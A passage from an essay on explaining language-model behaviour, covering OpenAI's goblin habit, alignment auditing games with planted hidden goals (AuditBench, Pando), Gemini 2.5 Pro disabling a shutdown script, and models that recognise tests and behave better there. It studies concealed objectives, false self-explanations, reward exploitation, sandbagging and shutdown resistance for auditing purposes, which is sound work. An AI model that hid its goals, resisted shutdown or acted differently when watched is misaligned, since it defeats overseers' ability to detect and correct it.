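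Instructions may also act through the same directions. *Neural Transparency* (2025) graded system prompts on five levels by how strongly they called for a given trait, such as sycophancy, and found that the model's activity along the trait's direction rose roughly in line with the grade. This suggests that training and prompts can both change the same behaviour: training alters the weights that set the activity, while a prompt alters the activity for one conversation. But none of these experiments used GPT-4o, so they do not establish what happened inside it.

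### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI investigated a less serious habit more thoroughly. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training. After GPT-5.1's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed another rise.

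The first clue was that the goblins appeared mostly in replies from one personality. ChatGPT let users choose a personality at the time, and the system prompt for the one called "Nerdy" included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as elsewhere.

The prompt was therefore part of the explanation, but it said nothing about goblins. OpenAI next compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets examined. (These answers may have differed in other ways too. If the ones with goblins were also funnier, the reward could have been responding to the humour.)

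That left the goblins in replies from people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the words during training, with the Nerdy prompt and without it, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. It concludes that the habit spread from the rewarded setting to the rest. It also describes a feedback loop that could have kept this going:

- the reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain goblins;
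- the model writes more answers with goblins in them;
- some of its answers become examples for further training, from which a model learns to write about goblins more readily.

A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause of the mentions. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, so anyone can compare how Codex behaves with and without it.

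Compared with the GPT-4o posts, this account has a clearer contrast, figures for where the behaviour appeared, and a reward that OpenAI examined separately from the others. It also partly answers Tinbergen's evolution question. GPT-5.5 had a habit, probably inherited through training examples, that no longer served the purpose OpenAI had designed the reward for. Rahwan and colleagues compare such leftovers to the human hand, whose bones make sense only if you know that it developed from a fish's fin. But all the evidence comes from OpenAI, and the decisive experiment is missing. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but its post gives no figures for a model trained afterwards.

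### Does the past matter once the mechanism is known?

Suppose researchers could one day describe exactly how GPT-5.5 comes to write "goblin". Would an explanation still have to mention the Nerdy reward?

There is a good argument that it would not. Training affects a reply only through the weights it leaves behind. If W stands for the weights, H for the training history and E for the reply, then with the input and the software held fixed,

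P(E | do(W = w), H = h) = P(E | do(W = w))

for any history h that could have led to those weights. If engineers arrived at exactly the same numbers by another route, or typed them in by hand, the model would write about goblins just as often. By Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance, history is a detail that the explanation can leave out. Biologists make a related point. *Darwin in Mind*, a critique of evolutionary psychology, argues that an account of how the mind evolved cannot by itself explain how the brain works, because these are logically distinct questions. Evolutionary accounts may suggest a mechanism, but somebody then has to test it.

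The argument is sound for a single reply from a single model, but it fails when the thing to be explained is a pattern across models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have different weights, so three perfect descriptions of their mechanisms would explain the goblins in each model separately but not why all three models had them. A reward and the training examples descended from it would explain the whole series. An engineer could also learn from them, but not from the mechanism in GPT-5.5, that repairing this one model would not stop the next one from learning the same habit.

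Holding the weights fixed also makes it impossible to answer the question most people were asking about GPT-4o, which was why it flattered them now when it had not done so before. That question compares two sets of weights, and the equation above takes one set as given. Only something that happened between the two versions can explain the difference, and that is part of the model's history.

Whether an explanation must cite training history depends on the contrast being explained, but a historical explanation still needs evidence. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reasoning from the training objective to the behaviour, because people define the objective explicitly and so understand it well. OpenAI had defined its own rewards in April 2025 but did not foresee the flattery. Once a behaviour is known, it is easy to find a reward that might have encouraged it.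 Thumbs-up data would have sounded just as convincing as an explanation if GPT-4o's answers had become too brief or had contained too many jokes. A second training run without the suspected reward would test whether it caused the behaviour. That would be expensive for a model of this size, but a smaller model trained on the same rewards might show whether the effect occurs at all.

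## A model with a hidden goal, audited with and without access to its internals

OpenAI could only suspect which of its changes had made GPT-4o flatter people. To test how well investigators can identify such causes, researchers sometimes train a model to have a particular flaw, give it to people who don't know what the flaw is, and compare their answers with the truth. The investigation is called an *alignment audit*, and the whole exercise is called an *auditing game*.

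### Four teams and a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents that described such errors, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited errors that were described in the documents but never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just separate habits. Further training made it conceal this aim when asked.

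Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the hidden goal. Their methods included prompts designed to reveal the goal, searches of the training data, and *sparse autoencoders*, networks that represent a model's internal activity as a small number of active features.

The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The training data could therefore help explain their success, which people often take as evidence that auditors need to look inside a model.

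| | With training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| With weights | three teams, all successful | no team |
| Without weights | no team | one team, unsuccessful |

The game covered only two of the four possible combinations of access to weights and data, so nobody can tell from it whether the weights, the data or the combination made the difference. Four teams is also a very small sample. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

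The training data would have been valuable even to a team with no interpretability tools, because it contained written descriptions of the errors. In a follow-up analysis, Marks and colleagues found that semantic search, which looks for passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline on the same data. Success with an internal tool is weaker evidence of the tool's value when a plain search can do the same job. Similarly, researchers could explain the racial disparity in the care-management score because they knew what the score had been trained to predict.

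Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the game many times without remembering the answer. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to finding the aim. But Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so the rates may not hold for other models.

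In one run, internal evidence led an agent to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked an ordinary question, requesting advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model's answer confirmed the guess by including bottled water among the things to pack. Neither step shows why the model has the habit. To explain the habit, an investigator has to connect it with the model's other odd habits and with what the model learned about reward models.

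### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single planted goal can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic or belong to its fellows programme, planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have each behaviour, which made 56 models. Two copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, both models were trained not to confess, one more strongly than the other.

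The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

Three of the extra tools make a model produce unusual text. *Prefilling* forces it to begin its reply with chosen words. *User sampling* has it write the user's next message instead of its own. *Text completion* drops the chat format and has it continue raw text. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which another model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the results.

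| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| chat only | 35.5% |
| prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last row involves the model's internals. It uses the kind of steering researchers tried with the persona vectors for flattery. Other internal tools did better, but none beat the three assisted tools. On models that had learned from documents, with the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they did three or four percentage points worse than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average for any type of model.

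Careful questioning worked better than examining the model's internals, at least with this investigator. But it involved removing the chat format or making the model write the user's side of the conversation, which most people who use a commercial chatbot can't do. The best tool also worked partly by drawing out the training data. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, presumably because a model continuing raw text tends to reproduce the kind of document it learned from. The gains were much smaller on models that had learned from conversations. When those models also had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

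Averages also obscure cases where an internal tool was decisive. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, after seeing features related to AI governance and criticism of government and asking about AI policy. With either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion, it succeeded in 15. None of the internal tools helped with the model that was positive only towards Anthropic's researchers. When user sampling made that model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent could then compare how it treated people from different companies.

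Some tools found the right evidence but the agent didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also misread behavioural evidence, mistaking another model's growing enthusiasm for sycophancy even though summaries of its conversations described the enthusiasm quite directly. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. A low score may therefore reflect a poor tool or an investigator who couldn't interpret what the tool found, and a better investigator might change the ranking.

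Behavioural access is not always enough to audit a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which it was insufficient to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also warn that their own models may be easier to audit than a model whose faults developed gradually, because each had acquired one behaviour through narrow training.

### When a model's own explanation is false

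In comparisons like these, a tool that appears to reveal a model's rule may add nothing if the model will describe that rule when asked in the right way. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the *elicitation confounder* in *Pando* and control for it by training models to give true explanations, false ones or none.

The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields of information. The decision rules used between one and four of these fields. One set of models decided whether to violate a safety policy. The rule might be to violate it when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A model trained to explain itself falsely would attribute its decision to other fields, such as the user's authorisation.

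An AI investigator saw ten randomly chosen decisions by a model, sometimes along with the output of one tool. It then had to predict the model's decisions on new inputs.

| What the investigator had besides ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
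| sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when it answered truthfully. When it didn't, the best method was *relevance patching*, which estimates how much each field pushed the model towards yes or no. Circuit tracing, the type of method Anthropic used to study Haiku's addition, gave no reliable benefit.

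Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

A is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. D stands for the observed decisions, V for the model's explanation, W for the tool's output, X for a new input and Y for the model's decision on it. I measures how much information about Y the tool's output adds to the other information. If the model's explanation gives the complete rule, I is zero and no tool can improve accuracy. If I is 0.005 nats, a tool can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points.

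The researchers then found that about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores came from whether a field was part of the model's rule. For the logit lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of a network into words, only about 2% came from this, while 47% came from which field it was. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read the information, whereas relevance patching came much closer to identifying the fields that made a difference to its output.

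The sparse autoencoders may also have done badly because they were ready-made. Ready-made autoencoders, like those in *Pando* and *AuditBench*, learn their features from the original model, so they may have no good feature for a rule that researchers add later.

Even relevance patching helped more with identifying causes than with predicting decisions. In the models with no trained explanation, it raised prediction accuracy by 4.7 points and the investigator's score for naming the right fields by 16.8 points, from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. To predict a decision, an investigator needs to know that the estimated risk matters and also the level at which the answer changes. On the most complicated rules, every method predicted only 57% to 61% of decisions correctly.

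The design puts behavioural analysis at a disadvantage because the investigator couldn't choose the inputs. If a rule depends on only one of ten fields, an investigator who can choose inputs needs just ten decisions to identify it. The first is the decision on an original input, and the other nine come from moving nine of its fields, one at a time, to their opposite extremes. If none of these changes affects the decision, the rule depends on the tenth field. Zhong and colleagues list choosing the inputs as a next step. Looking inside the model is most useful when observations are scarce. In their tests, relevance patching led by about ten points when the investigator saw only three decisions, and its lead shrank as the number of decisions grew.

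### Trying the simplest method first

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, draws on experiences of this kind to recommend judging research on a model's internals by whether it helps with a concrete task. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop more complicated ones only when those fail.

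The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity, but came to think that this measure was a poor guide to their usefulness. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing them more directly, on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that had not appeared in training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than *linear probes*, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activity, and this was one reason the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that they looked promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality data until simple methods achieved similar results.

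One of the team's own investigations shows how far simple methods can go. While solving a series of maths problems on a computer, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They stopped there because they had found a difference-maker by editing the prompt. This is a good explanation of why the model resisted under one prompt and complied under the other. It doesn't show how the network weighed the two instructions, or whether the same conflict would cause trouble in a different task.

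The case against sparse autoencoders may be narrower than these results suggest. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are less effective for acting on known concepts but especially good for discovering unknown ones. The Google DeepMind team also calls them powerful for finding things nobody was looking for. Someone has to think of harmful intent before building a probe for it, but an auditor of a model with a hidden goal doesn't know what to look for. The *AuditBench* results count against a strong version of this argument, because the investigator didn't know the hidden behaviour either and still did better with assisted prompts.

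Judging everything by present tasks may also make research that is slow to produce results look useless for years. The team accepts that the more ambitious aim of fully reverse-engineering a network could still succeed with enough time and investment.

### An apple with a label on it

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give a philosophical argument for examining a system's internals that concerns failures nobody has thought to test for. They observe that most methods in explainable AI answer narrow questions, such as which parts of an input influenced one decision. Safety requires knowing what a system will do with inputs that nobody has tried. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so they argue that researchers also need to understand how a network's parts work together.

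Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. CLIP classifies an apple with a label saying "phone" on it as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this. A heatmap can show that the label influenced the classification, but not why CLIP relied on the written word instead of the fruit. Researchers studying the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made it easy to explain the mistake and predict similar ones. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous.

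The example is good, though it supports a slightly weaker conclusion than theirs. Anyone who thinks of writing a word on an apple can discover the fault in a minute, with no access to the network. The hard part is thinking of that test, and examining the neurons can give someone the idea. The neurons are also only a candidate cause until somebody changes their activity and the classification changes with it. They don't explain why CLIP developed this way either. Words in a picture on the internet often match the text beside the picture, so reading them presumably helped CLIP do well in training.

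Williams and colleagues share Kästner and Crook's enthusiasm for mechanisms, but they call the contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour misleading at best. They borrow Bechtel's phrase that investigators of mechanisms must look "down, around and up". The search for a mechanism begins with a behaviour that someone has carefully described, and researchers usually judge experiments on the parts by what the whole model does. In activation patching, for instance, they learn whether a component mattered by looking at the model's output.

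In practice, behavioural analysis and interpretability still contribute different things to an explanation. Behavioural analysis can establish when a behaviour appears without anyone knowing what happens inside the model. For example, CLIP misclassifies an apple when it carries a written label, and Gemini resists shutdown when its instructions conflict. Interpretability suggests which internal activity produces the behaviour, and sometimes reveals information that the model never outputs. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to reveal a user's gender while its internal activity strongly indicated that she was female. The refusal alone would not show this, although other prompts might have revealed it.

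### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural analysis assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. That assumption may be false if the model can recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the model may then behave better than it would elsewhere because it is being checked, or worse because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

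Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests. It misbehaves at rate a in those and at rate b in the others. The measured rate is

m = ra + (1 − r)b

If the model never misbehaves in a test it has recognised, a is zero. If b is 8%, a model that recognises half its tests has a measured rate of 4%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.4%, and the model would appear ten times safer although b hasn't changed.

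Something similar seems to have happened when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. Despite the research on sparse autoencoders, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

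This is the best argument in the section for having access to internals, because more tests of the same kind would have kept giving 0%. The true figure could be higher than 8%, because steering only partly removed the model's recognition of the test. It could also be lower, because subtracting a direction may disturb other things in the model and cause misbehaviour unrelated to the test. In Woodward's terms, the intervention might affect the behaviour by a route other than removing the recognition. Subtracting random directions of the same size would be a useful control.

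Some evidence comes from a case where the answer was known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting the model's internal activity made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two versions of Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in an Anthropic publication. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified test situations 12.5% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Someone who read only the transcripts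 would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study in which Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Recognising a test and acting on that recognition appear to be separate abilities. Test recognition is still a serious enough problem that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

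### When an internal finding misleads

Internal evidence can be just as misleading if nobody compares it with behaviour. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have. The agent then spent its time on false leads, which helps to explain why this tool did worse than chat alone. An auditor who trusted the confessions because they came from changing the model's internals would have reported problems that didn't exist. One obvious check is to ask the unaltered model to do what the steered model confessed to.

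The names researchers give to internal parts can also overstate how much is understood. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test where those features were known. A list of plausible features can therefore omit most of what matters, and readers cannot tell this from the list alone.

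*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the task in which a model chooses between Mary and John. Earlier researchers had studied the task in another small model, Pythia-160M, and labelled one of its attention heads a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary passages, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may fit the sentences the earlier researchers used, but it poorly describes what the head does elsewhere.

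An AI agent that Haklay and colleagues built to study circuits raised the doubt about this label, because its experiments did not consistently show the expected pattern. The agent's agreement with published explanations was harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1, the model it ran on, showed signs of having memorised the findings for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial clues, so the agent could give the accepted explanation without learning anything from its experiments. Testing it on an unpublished circuit would rule out memorisation, but researchers would have no accepted answer to compare with unless they had planted one.
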